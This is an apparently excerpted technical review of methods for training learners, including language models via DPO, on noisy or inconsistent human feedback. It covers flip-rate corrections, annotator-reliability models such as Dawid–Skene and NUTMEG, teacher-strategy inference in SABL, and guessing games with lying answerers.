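On average, the corrected loss on data with flipped labels equals the ordinary loss on clean data, so the learner doesn't need to identify which labels were flipped.

At a flip rate of 30%, the corrected loss gives the loss as labelled a weight of 1.75 and the loss with labels swapped a weight of −0.75, which add up to 1. At a gap of 2, the ordinary loss is 0.13 for a true label and 2.13 for a flipped one, while the corrected loss is −1.37 for the true label and 3.63 for the flipped one. With weights of 70% and 30%, the corrected values average 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss for a true label, but they are five points apart instead of two.

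The learner needs more data to average out these larger swings. The error bounds that Chowdhury and colleagues derive imply that, at a flip rate of e, a learner needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as it would with clean labels. That is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. These bounds apply to a simple class of policies and assume that the original model's responses cover the relevant possibilities well. For neural networks in general, part of the error may remain however much data there is.

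### Label smoothing has the opposite effect

Practitioners often use label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023. It treats each label as slightly uncertain:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) × loss as labelled + e × loss with labels swapped

The smoothed loss has a plus sign where the corrected loss has a minus, and it omits the division. The plus sign makes the effect of the label noise worse. If 30% of the labels are already flipped, smoothing them by another 30% gives the true label an average weight of 0.58 and the opposite label 0.42, so the learner trains as though 42% of the labels were flipped. Where ordinary DPO stopped at a gap of 0.85, the smoothed version stops at 0.32.

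Smoothing does have the advantage of discouraging the policy from becoming very confident about any one pair, whereas the corrected loss encourages confidence. At a flip rate of 30%, the corrected loss pushes the recorded winner up with a strength of at least 0.75, however wide the gap already is. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this push goes the wrong way on flipped labels, and they rely on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh it. A network flexible enough to fit every pair separately could widen the gaps for flipped labels too. Their proof avoids this by assuming a limit on the size of the scores.

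The task in their main experiment was for GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. They took the true scores from a separate sentiment classifier and used them to make 10,000 training comparisons, excluding near-ties. They then flipped each label with 40% probability.

| Method | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO on flipped labels | 0.88 |
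| DPO with label smoothing | 0.83 |
| DPO with the corrected loss | 0.99 |
| Separate reward model, flipped labels | 0.78 |
| Separate reward model with label smoothing | 0.87 |
| Separate reward model with the corrected loss | 0.94 |

Ordinary DPO still scored 0.88 with 40% of the labels reversed, which supports the claim that random slips largely average out. The correction recovered the rest of the lost performance. Smoothing made DPO worse, as expected from the arithmetic, but helped when the researchers trained a separate reward model. This may be because a second stage of training then exploits whatever the reward model overrates, so it is more valuable to keep the rewards from becoming too extreme.

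The film-review test favours the correction because the researchers created the flips by exactly the process it assumes and knew the rate. They also tried real comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, where the true flip rate is unknown. They tested assumed rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% worked best. Another language model judged how often the trained policy's answers beat the answers people had preferred. With GPT-2 Large, ordinary DPO improved this win rate by 22.2%, and the corrected loss improved it by 24.3%. With the larger Llama-2-7b, the improvements were 45.8% and 51.2%. Smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO with both models. The gains from the correction are in the expected direction but much smaller than in the film-review test, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

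### Advise, a learner with a number for the teacher's reliability

The same approach works for right/wrong labels on single actions. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) introduced Advise, a method for learning from both a human teacher and the learner's own score in a game. They assume that the teacher knows the right action and that each label is correct with probability C, which they call the teacher's consistency, so the labels' flip rate is 1 − C.

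The probability that an action is right follows the formula from the example of the five answers, with the 3 replaced by D, the number of "right" labels for the action minus the number of "wrong" ones:

C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

For a surplus of three, this gives 0.98 at C = 0.8 but only 0.65 at C = 0.55. A teacher at 0.55 would need a surplus of 21 to reach 0.98. Since that teacher gives on average only one more correct label than incorrect labels in every ten, this would take about 210 labels on the same action in the same situation, compared with about five for the teacher at 0.8.

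At C = 0.8, each label changes the log odds by ln 4, or about 1.39, the same value as the earlier gap between A and B. Here, though, it measures how far the learner can trust one label. Advise cannot represent one action being only slightly better than another.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that each situation has a single best action, so evidence for one action counts against the others. The learner turns the labels into a probability for each action and multiplies it by the probability it has worked out from its own play. When C is close to 0.5, the labels make all actions about equally probable, and the learner relies almost entirely on its own experience.

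They compared Advise with three methods that have no model of the teacher's consistency. All three turn "right" into positive points and "wrong" into negative points. Reward Shaping adds these points to the game score, Action Biasing uses them only when choosing an action, and Control Sharing sometimes picks the action with the most points. The games were versions of Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid, with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger on a four-by-four grid, with two cars and two water hazards. Simulated teachers gave the labels, so the researchers could set how often the teacher answered and how often the answer was right.

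The table gives each method's total reward over 300 games relative to a learner with no teacher, as a fraction of the maximum possible. A negative number means the learner would have done better without the teacher. The labels for the last two teachers are swapped in the published table's header, so the rows here follow the paper's text.

| Simulated teacher | Game | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward Shaping |
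|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, always right | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Answers half the time, right 80% of the time | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Always answers, right 55% of the time | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Answers a tenth of the time, always right | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
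| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The purpose of the number C is clearest with the near-random teacher. In Pac-Man, this teacher's feedback lowered Control Sharing to −2.87 and hurt the other two rivals less. Advise came out at −0.01, so the feedback barely hurt it.

Advise did worse than Action Biasing and Reward Shaping with the moderate teacher in Pac-Man, although the results varied enough that the gap with Reward Shaping may mean little. Griffith and colleagues suggest that Action Biasing gives feedback too much influence, but that feedback was frequent enough here for the extra influence to help the learner towards the goal without trapping it in loops.

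The comparison also gave Advise an advantage. The researchers gave it the true value of C, but tuned the other three methods for the perfect teacher and kept those settings for the imperfect ones. To address this, they reran Action Biasing with different numbers of points for "right". In Pac-Man, Action Biasing with 1,000 points beat the learner with no teacher when labels were right 80% of the time, but the same setting did great harm when they were right 55% of the time, where the best setting was zero. The best number of points therefore depends on the teacher's reliability, so even a method without an error model has to account for reliability somewhere. The other three methods also needed new point settings when the game changed. In a larger version of Frogger, Advise still learned faster than the learner with no teacher, while the other three had almost no effect.

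In a different task, *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) found that simulated teachers who were right 80% of the time barely helped the learner, while those who were right 95% of the time helped almost as much as perfect ones. Making the learner less likely to follow its teacher's advice reduced the harm from wrong advice.

Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with the wrong value of C. The teacher answered half the time and was right 80% of the time. With C set to 55%, Advise learned about as slowly as it would have with no teacher. With C set to 100%, it learned faster in both games than with the correct value. Similarly, giving this same teacher too much influence helped Action Biasing in Pac-Man. Griffith and colleagues recommend overestimating C slightly, but warn that too high a value can fix the learner on a bad policy when feedback is rare, because there may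 be no later labels to correct an early mistake.

A wrong value of C is often tolerable because, for any C above one half, the formula ranks an action with more "right" labels above one with fewer. Within that range, an error changes how quickly the learner becomes confident but not which action ranks higher. A value on the wrong side of one half would reverse the ranking.

These tests have the same limitation as the film-review experiment, because the simulated teachers made the kind of errors that the method assumes. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that people can be inconsistent in a systematic way. Someone training a rat to pull a chain deliberately rewards it first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it, so the early feedback stops being a good guide to what the trainer wants. Griffith and colleagues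 replied that the early feedback would still steer the learner's exploration towards the chain, and that the learner's own reward would produce the right behaviour once the feedback stopped. That reply is reasonable for a game with a score, but it doesn't help a chatbot whose only guide to a good answer is the teachers' judgement.

### Finding the error rate

Every method here needs a value for C or e, but this value is not known in advance for any real teacher. Critics of Advise have made this point repeatedly, and several later methods estimate the value from the feedback itself.

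The simplest way to estimate how often slips occur is to ask the same question twice. If slips are independent and occur with probability e, the two answers disagree when exactly one is a slip, which has probability 2e(1 − e). In the retest of preferences over ChatGPT answers, the disagreement rate of 32% implies a slip rate of very roughly 20% or 80%, since a teacher who is wrong 80% of the time agrees with herself as often as one who is wrong 20% of the time.

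*Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) extends Advise with expectation–maximisation. The learner starts with a guess at C and estimates how likely each action is to be right. It then revises C to match how often the teacher's labels agree with those probabilities, and repeats the two steps. It does this separately for each situation and action, and combines the results into a running average for each teacher. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) also estimates C during training and uses it to limit the influence of unreliable teachers. Advise typically needs a lot of feedback before it helps much, so *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines such estimates with a rule for asking questions where the answer should be most informative.

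For comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues propose choosing the flip rate by cross-validation: training with several rates and keeping the one that works best on comparisons set aside from training. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* estimates the rate more directly. It divides the comparisons into groups, fits the scores on four of them, and measures the flip rate on comparisons not used in the fitting. Measuring it on the training data would underestimate it, because the fitted scores have already adapted to some of the flips. The procedure also re-estimates the overall scale of the scores together with the flip rate. Small gaps between scores and flips both cause reversals, but only flips cause many reversals between options that are far apart.

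As with C in the example of the five answers, the learner can identify the flip rate only if it assumes that people are right more often than not. If every score changes sign and the flip rate changes from e to 1 − e, the predicted probability of each recorded answer stays the same, so the learner cannot tell the two cases apart by collecting more comparisons.

Estimates of error rates can be useful even when they are imperfect. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) deals with right/wrong rewards for language models and uses one error rate for bad responses marked good and another for good responses marked bad. It estimates both rates from data, then corrects the rewards. In its analysis, the main effect of inaccurate estimates is to multiply a term in the training objective by a common factor. For example, if the estimated rates add up to 0.4 and the true ones add up to 0.3, this factor is 0.6 /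 0.7, or about 0.86.

All these estimates depend on the slips being independent. Retesting an annotator doesn't reveal a settled false belief such as the one about Sydney, and comparing annotators can increase the error. If most of them share the belief, the few who know that Canberra is the capital will look unreliable, and a learner that weights people by their estimated reliability will give those few even less weight.

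## The view that errors have causes and the teacher should be modelled

An annotator who is right 80% of the time overall may be right about 95% of short answers and only 65% of long ones. A learner that has only the overall figure gives her judgments too little weight on short answers and too much on long ones. This is the basic argument for modelling the teacher in more detail. Errors depend on who is judging, what they are judging and how they like to teach, and a learner that models these factors can get information from feedback that otherwise looks like noise.

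### What a teacher's silence means

Advise and many other methods ignore silence. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues treat it as a third kind of answer, alongside praise and criticism. Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), assumes that the teacher first decides whether an action was right, and misjudges it with probability e. She then decides whether to respond at all. R is the probability that she stays silent when she thinks the action was right, and W is the probability that she stays silent when she thinks it was wrong. These two numbers describe her teaching strategy. Together with e, they give the probability of each response:

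| Response | After a right action | After a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − e)(1 − R) | e(1 − R) |
| Criticism | e(1 − W) | (1 − e)(1 − W) |
| Silence | (1 − e)R + eW | eR + (1 − e)W |

Suppose the error rate is 20% and the teacher only ever praises, so R is 0 and W is 1. She praises 80% of right actions and is silent after the 20% she misjudges. She is silent after 80% of wrong actions. Silence is four times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, and praise is four times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, so her silence is as strong evidence as her praise. For a teacher who only criticises, the ratio for silence is reversed, and silence suggests approval. If R and W are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was right.

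Loftin and colleagues tested the method by having people teach an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. For each point, SABL starts with a 25% probability that each direction is correct. If the dog runs left and the praise-only teacher says nothing, the probability that left is correct falls to about 8%, and the probability for each of the other directions rises to about 31%. If she praises the dog instead, the probability for left rises to 57%.

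A learner that assumes the wrong teaching strategy can get stuck. If SABL assumes that this teacher only criticises, it treats her silence as approval and raises its probability for left to 57%. SABL always chooses the most likely direction, so the dog runs left again the next time a rat appears there. After another silence, the probability rises to 84%.

### Working out the teacher's strategy

The learner rarely knows the teacher's strategy in advance. An extended version, I-SABL (Inferring SABL), infers it from situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right. Suppose the teacher has praised the dog several times for running left at one rat and has said nothing when it ran in other directions. Left is almost certainly right there, so her silences followed wrong actions, and she probably teaches mainly by praise. So if she said nothing when the dog ran up and then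 down at a different rat, both directions are probably wrong, even though she has never given explicit feedback about that rat.

Each inference depends on the other, so I-SABL alternates between them using expectation–maximisation. It takes its best guess at the right actions and works out how probable each combination of R and W is. It then scores every action again:

score = α × (praises − criticisms) + β × silences

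α is positive as long as the teacher is right more often than not. β is an average over the possible strategies. It starts at zero, becomes negative if the teacher's silences seem to follow wrong actions, and becomes positive if they seem to follow right ones. For a teacher who only praises, β approaches −α, so one silence counts as much as one criticism.

Loftin and colleagues ran two online studies with volunteers, who decided when to stop training. The first study compared SABL with two learners that treat praise as +1 and criticism as −1 and choose the action with the highest average. SABL learned the right direction for all twelve points in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the learner that ignored silence and 19% for the one that counted silence as 0.

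This result doesn't show that interpreting silence helps. In that study SABL assumed that the teacher was equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions, so it ignored silence too, and its advantage must have come from something else. It treated feedback as evidence about which action was right, and it counted only the teacher's last response to each action, so she could correct a mistake immediately.

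The second study compared SABL with I-SABL to test the value of inferring the strategy. I-SABL learned all twelve directions in 50% of sessions, against 23% for SABL. They were about equally quick to get half or three quarters of the directions right, which makes sense because I-SABL needs some settled cases before it can work out the strategy. The study was small, and only 26 of its 43 volunteers finished training at least one dog.

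### How people actually teach

How much I-SABL can gain depends on how often people stay silent for a reason. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) classified the 227 training sessions from the two studies. The volunteers mainly praised in 125 sessions (55%), both praised and criticised in 93, mainly criticised in 6 and rarely responded in 3. The sessions came from about a hundred people, but the 2014 paper mistakenly described these figures as numbers of participants.

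Many of those volunteers came from dog-training forums, where the standard advice is to reward good behaviour and ignore bad. They were more common in the second study, where 62 of 83 sessions began with mainly praise, compared with 64 of 144 in the first. This probably explains why SABL's success rate fell from 53% to 23% between the studies. When Loftin and colleagues paid online workers to do the same task, the workers both praised and criticised in 446 of 519 sessions (86%). I-SABL offers much less benefit with teachers like these.

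It also seems to have little downside. The researchers simulated teachers on a larger task, a 15 by 15 grid with 192 possible combinations of goal and obstacles to avoid. The table shows the average number of steps before the learner identified the right behaviour.

| Simulated teacher | I-SABL | SABL assuming both praise and criticism | SABL assuming mainly praise | SABL assuming mainly criticism |
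|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and criticises | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mainly praises | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| Mainly criticises | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

For the first two teachers, I-SABL did nearly as well as the version of SABL with the correct assumption, and for the third it was somewhat slower. A learner that assumed the opposite of the teacher's strategy did far worse than one that ignored silence. These teachers followed the learner's error model, so the results provide little evidence of how I-SABL copes with people who teach in some other way.

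In about 15% of sessions in the first study, the volunteer changed strategy between the first half and the second. One volunteer praised every correct response at first, later praised correct responses only at random, and ignored wrong ones throughout. This volunteer's silence was therefore much weaker evidence of a wrong response later in the session, but I-SABL assumes that R and W stay fixed. Other volunteers complained of pressing the wrong button or pressing it too late, and a late press can attach praise to the wrong action. Loftin and colleagues estimated that 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit feedback was wrong.

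An experiment with Pac-Man seemed to show that silence usually means approval. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 people judge videos of the game, who stayed silent 30% of the time. The researchers gave the judgements to Advise and tried counting each silence as approval, counting it as disapproval, and ignoring it. Counting it as approval worked best, even for the teachers they had told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

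The videos may explain this. They showed fairly competent play, and the researchers found that approving every move helped the learner more than disapproving of every move. Suppose nine moves in ten are good and silence is four times as likely after a bad move. A move met with silence then still has a 9 / (9 + 4), or 69%, chance of being good. Counting silence as approval would help the learner even though the teachers used it to express mild disapproval. Cederborg and colleagues recognise that the quality of play contributed to their result and call for tests in other settings.

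Their study also shows how easily a researcher can mistake good feedback for error. They compared the human teachers with a simulated teacher that criticised any departure from one winning strategy. On the harder board, the learner averaged 354 points with no teacher, 372 with the simulated teacher and 413 with the human teachers. People who approved of other ways to win would have looked unreliable if the researchers had judged them against the simulated teacher.

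### Estimating each annotator's reliability

When several annotators judge the same items, a learner can also estimate how reliable each one is without knowing the right answers. The standard method comes from medicine, where several people may record the same fact about a patient and nobody can check it. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from such records.

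Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each label for each true answer. This is more informative than a single accuracy figure. A lenient annotator might mark 40% of harmful responses as harmful, but only 5% of harmless ones. She is then eight times as likely to mark a response as harmful if it is harmful. Her harmless label is only weak evidence that a response is harmless, because she also gives it to 60% of harmful responses.

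Suppose that Ana is right 90% of the time, that Ben and Cara are each right 60% of the time, and that half of all responses are harmful. Ana marks a response as harmful, and the other two mark it as harmless. If the response is harmful, the probability of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is harmless, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The response therefore has an 80% chance of being harmful, although the majority marked it as harmless.

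The learner can find these accuracies by expectation–maximisation, starting from the majority vote. This can work without any known answers because how often annotators agree depends on how accurate they are. Each annotator's accuracy can be written as (1 + a) / 2, where a is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If errors are independent and equally likely for both kinds of response, two annotators agree with probability (1 + a₁a₂) / 2.

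Ana has an a of 0.8, and Ben and Cara have 0.2 each. Ana agrees with each of them 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time. From these rates the learner can calculate the product of each pair's a values, which is 0.16 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cara, and 0.04 for Ben and Cara. Multiplying the two products that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which is the square of her 0.8. With only two annotators, the learner would have one product and two unknowns, and could not tell which annotator was better.

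The calculation fails badly when errors are not independent. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the Dawid–Skene model assumes each annotator behaves the same way throughout and that, once the true label is fixed, one annotator's answer gives no information about another's. If Ben instead copies all of Cara's answers, they agree 100% of the time, and the same calculation estimates that both are always right and that Ana is right only 58% of the time. Two annotators with the same false belief would have a similar effect.

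Another weakness is that the model treats all items with the same true label as equally difficult. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the probability of a correct label is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability × ease)). An annotator with ability 1 labels an item with ease 2 correctly 88% of the time, and guesses when the ease is 0. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with ability in place of the rationality coefficient and ease in place of the gap between scores.

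Researchers now use the same approach with preference data for language models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability together with the hidden true preference for each comparison. It then weights each comparison in training according to the labels annotators gave it.

### Separating carelessness from disagreement between groups

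All these models assume that each item has one true label, so they count a minority's honest disagreement as error. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead gives each item a separate true label for each group of annotators. It also gives each annotator a probability of being careless. An annotator gives her group's label unless she is being careless, in which case she follows a habit of her own, such as nearly always choosing "harmless". The learner estimates the groups' labels and the annotators' carelessness together.

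If most younger annotators call a joke harmless and most older ones call it offensive, NUTMEG can keep both labels. But it treats an older annotator as careless if she keeps disagreeing with the other older annotators.

The main test used 150 simulated annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. Ivey and colleagues varied how often the groups disagreed and how often annotators were careless. The correlation between annotators' estimated and true reliability averaged 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes each item has one true label. As the groups disagreed more often, the methods that assume a single true label became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view, while NUTMEG recovered most of it.

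The method needs enough judgements from each group. When a group made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on that group's views. A group of 10% would have needed more than 15 labels per item. If five annotators are drawn at random for each item, about 59% of items will have nobody from the 10% group, compared with 17% for the 30% group.

Ivey and colleagues also trained classifiers on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education. Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted the spread of each group's politeness ratings better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. The researchers suspect that disagreement about offensiveness did not follow those groups, since people of the same age or education can differ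 about whether friendly swearing is offensive. Such disagreement is a problem for NUTMEG because it treats any departure from the group's label as carelessness, even when an annotator has thought hard about a view that is unusual for her group.

### Errors that depend on the item

Other researchers look at what annotators were judging. Chapters of text are harder to compare than single sentences, so errors may be concentrated in particular kinds of comparison. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate flip rate for each comparison from three properties of the two responses: their length, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the rewards the policy currently gives them. The method takes the average and the difference of each property across the two responses, and a logistic formula with seven parameters turns these six features into a flip probability e.

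The training loss then adjusts the Bradley–Terry probability for flips in the usual way, but with a separate flip rate e for each comparison. At a gap of 2, the push from a flipped label is 0.88 under ordinary DPO and about 0.05 with an estimated flip rate of 40%. At 50% the label has no effect, and above 50% training pushes the policy towards the recorded loser.

The method, called FA-DPO, first trains the policy in the ordinary way, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. It then alternates between improving the flip estimates and improving the policy. The researchers tested it on two preference datasets in which they had flipped labels according to the same kinds of feature. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked clean test pairs correctly after training.

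| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | HH_Golden, no added flips | HH_Golden, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68% | 52% | 99% | 59% |
| Corrected loss with a constant flip rate | 70% | 48% | 97% | 57% |
| FA-DPO | 73% | 71% | 100% | 99% |

These results make a strong case against assuming a constant error rate when errors are concentrated. The researchers flipped a label whenever a formula gave it a flip probability of at least 80%, so comparisons with certain features had nearly all their labels reversed. Too few correct labels remained for that kind of comparison to outweigh the reversed ones. FA-DPO could still learn from the other comparisons what good responses looked like, and then detect that the labels on one kind of comparison consistently contradicted what it had learned.

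Human errors are unlikely to follow such a sharp rule. To make the test harder, the researchers let FA-DPO use only the length features when they had added flips. The data without added flips are a better guide to ordinary use, and on those data FA-DPO gained little over ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback, another language model preferred FA-DPO's responses to those of the starting model 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO. On HH_Golden, it preferred FA-DPO's responses 88.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for ordinary DPO.

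FA-DPO also uses the policy's predictions to estimate how often annotators flip labels, while training the policy on those same labels. The paper proves that the policy will be right if the flip rates are accurate, and that training will find the right flip rates if the policy's predictions are accurate. Neither proof covers the case where both start out wrong. If annotators want different things from long answers than from short ones, and the policy has learned mainly from short ones, FA-DPO could treat their preferences about long answers as errors.

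### Groups of users with similar preferences

A different problem arises when a robot has to suit many users who each give only a little feedback. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose sorting users into a few groups and training one policy for each. Their proposal is meant for devices such as powered exoskeletons, which support people's legs as they walk. Regulators in the United States require software validation and clinical evaluation for medical exoskeletons, so a manufacturer could hardly validate a new policy for every customer.

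Their method, PREC, first trains a neural network, without any human judgements, to represent the robot's behaviour by predicting how each action will change the robot's position and movement. It then trains one reward model per group on top of this shared network, using good/bad labels. It puts each user in the group whose reward model best predicts that user's labels, retrains the reward models, and repeats. Each reward model also gives a small weight to users outside its group, so that the model for a group with only two or three members doesn't fit their mistakes too closely.

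Fifty labels are far too few to train a good reward model for one person, but they can be enough to place that person in a group. Suppose one group's reward model gives each of a user's labels a probability of 0.7, and another's gives each 0.6. After 50 labels, the odds in favour of the first group are (0.7 / 0.6)⁵⁰, or more than 2,000 to 1. Thirty users with 50 labels each supply 1,500 labels, so each of five reward models can learn from about 300.

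Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 simulated users. The users differed in how much they cared about three qualities, such as saving energy, keeping the body steady and walking with a regular gait. The researchers scored how well each method's groups matched these preferences, from −1 to 1. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative 0.62. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative 0.27, even though that alternative had access to the three qualities and PREC did not.

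The policies for three or five groups also satisfied users better than a single policy for everyone or methods that modelled each user separately. This was true for both the average user and the least satisfied 30%, and largely remained so when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. However, the simulated users' tastes varied along only three dimensions, and Kim and colleagues have not yet tried PREC with real people or physical robots.

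### How much data a richer model needs

The main practical objection to modelling the teacher in more detail is that there are more parameters to estimate, and most teachers supply little data. According to *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012), the Dawid–Skene model with J annotators and K possible labels has (JK + 1)(K − 1) free parameters. With 150 annotators, that is 301 parameters for a choice between harmful and harmless, and 3,004 for a five-point scale. NUTMEG's main simulation had only 2,500 labels, which would be less than one per parameter on such a scale.

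One remedy is to start from what annotators have in common. *TrueLabel + Confusions* gives each annotator her own confusion matrix but pulls it towards a shared one. For example, if annotators are right 80% of the time on average, a learner could start each newcomer with 20 imaginary labels, 16 of them right. A newcomer who gets two of her first four real labels right then has an estimated accuracy of 18 / 24, or 75%, instead of 50%. If she is right half the time over 200 real labels, her estimate falls to 53%.

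Models can also share parameters in other ways. FA-DPO uses the same seven numbers for every annotator, so it needs little data per person, but it can't distinguish a careful annotator from a careless one. PREC shares a reward model within each group, and I-SABL adds only two numbers per teacher.

Better data collection can help as much as a better model. Asking an annotator to judge the same item more than once reveals momentary slips, and giving several annotators the same items shows who is more reliable. Weak annotators need to share many items, though. Ben and Cara agree on 52% of items, and they would need about 2,500 shared items to put that rate two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

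If an annotator is right 80% of the time, a hundred items with known answers would measure their accuracy to within about eight percentage points. Such items can also expose false beliefs that annotators share, but they exist only for questions whose answers someone can check.

In many datasets, annotators judge few of the same items. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that annotators usually label only part of a dataset, because having everyone label everything costs much more. In PRISM, participants scored responses in their own conversations, so two people rarely judged the same text. The learner can still compare such people indirectly, as PREC does with users who judged different trajectories, but the comparison then depends on how well its reward models generalise across trajectories.

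It's unclear whether more data would be enough for some of the richer models. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) reports that researchers have proved when the basic Dawid–Skene model is identifiable, meaning that enough data will reveal its true parameters. It describes the question as unresolved for extensions that include both item difficulty and annotator ability.

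## The view that a learner should withstand errors it does not model

A detailed model of the teacher needs data that most projects don't have, and it can still leave out the cause of error that matters. Some researchers therefore don't model how people err. They assume only that the errors are limited in number or influence, and look for the learner that does best in the worst case within that limit. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues that collecting more data is unlikely to remove the noise in human preferences, and that methods with an explicit noise model may rely on unrealistic assumptions.

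### A teacher who may lie

A guessing game illustrates the idea. One player thinks of a number up to a million, and the other tries to find it with yes/no questions. Twenty questions are enough if the answers are true, because each question can halve the numbers that remain. In *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, a survey that also covers dishonest teachers, Bshouty (2017) recounts that the mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked how many questions would be needed if the first player could lie once or twice. Alfréd Rényi had asked something similar, so the game is named after both. A lie here is any false answer, including an honest mistake.

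If at most k answers in the whole game are false, the questioner can ask every question 2k + 1 times and take the majority answer. The true answer will appear at least k + 1 times. This works for any pattern of lies, including lies told at random, only on hard questions, or when they do the most damage.

With k = 1, the questioner asks each question three times. If the answers are yes, no and yes, the "no" must be the lie, because the teacher can lie at most once. Finding one of 16 numbers takes four questions with an honest teacher and twelve with this method. If the questioner stops repeating a question once two answers match, the total falls to at most nine, because a single lie can force only one extra question.

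Theorem of the Day, a website about mathematical theorems, describes a scheme that needs only seven questions. The questioner treats the number as four binary digits, a, b, c and d, and uses four questions to ask for them. In one version of the scheme, the other three questions are checks that ask whether the number of 1s is odd among a, b and d, among a, c and d, and among b, c and d. A false answer about a conflicts with the two checks that include a, while a false answer about d conflicts with all three. A false answer to a check conflicts with that check alone. Every possible lie produces a different set of conflicts, so the questioner can find and correct it. Six questions would not be enough, because six answers can form only 64 patterns. Each of the 16 numbers would need seven patterns, one for no lie and one for a lie in each of the six positions, which makes 112 in total.

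The saving over plain repetition grows with the size of the problem. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2021) show in *The Entropy of Lies* that when all n objects are equally likely and up to k answers may be lies, the best strategy takes roughly log₂ n + k log₂ log₂ n questions. For a million numbers, that is about 24 questions with one possible lie and 29 with two, while plain repetition takes 60 and 100. They get close to this using only questions of the form "is it at most c?", and use the same approach to sort a list when some comparisons are wrong.

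Bshouty calls a teacher persistent if she gives the same false answer every time a question is asked. Repeating questions is useless against such a teacher. The seven-question scheme still works, because its questions are all different and their answers constrain each other. If no other question bears on a persistent lie, the learner cannot correct it, and Bshouty's definition of success for this case does not count those items against the learner. The annotator who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia is even harder to handle, because she gives a false answer to every question that depends on her belief. The checks therefore confirm the error, and the number of false answers grows with the number of such questions.

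### When a fraction of the answers may be false

A fixed number of lies is an optimistic assumption for a long project. A more natural assumption is that up to some fraction of the answers may be false, but then repeating questions also raises the number of lies allowed. Suppose the learner has ten questions, asks each one 25 times, and allows for 10% false answers. That makes 25 lies out of 250 answers, enough to falsify every answer to one question. Asking each question 1,000 times does not help, because the allowance rises to 1,000 lies. With ten questions, majority voting is safe only if fewer than 5% of all answers are false.

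It also matters when the limit applies. If it applies only to the total, a teacher who may lie in 20 answers out of 100 can spend all 20 lies at the start. If it must hold at every point, at most four of the first 20 answers can be false, so the learner can rely on the early answers much more. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, found that each version of the rules has a threshold below which the learner can win with a number of questions proportional to log n, and above which the learner can't win at all.

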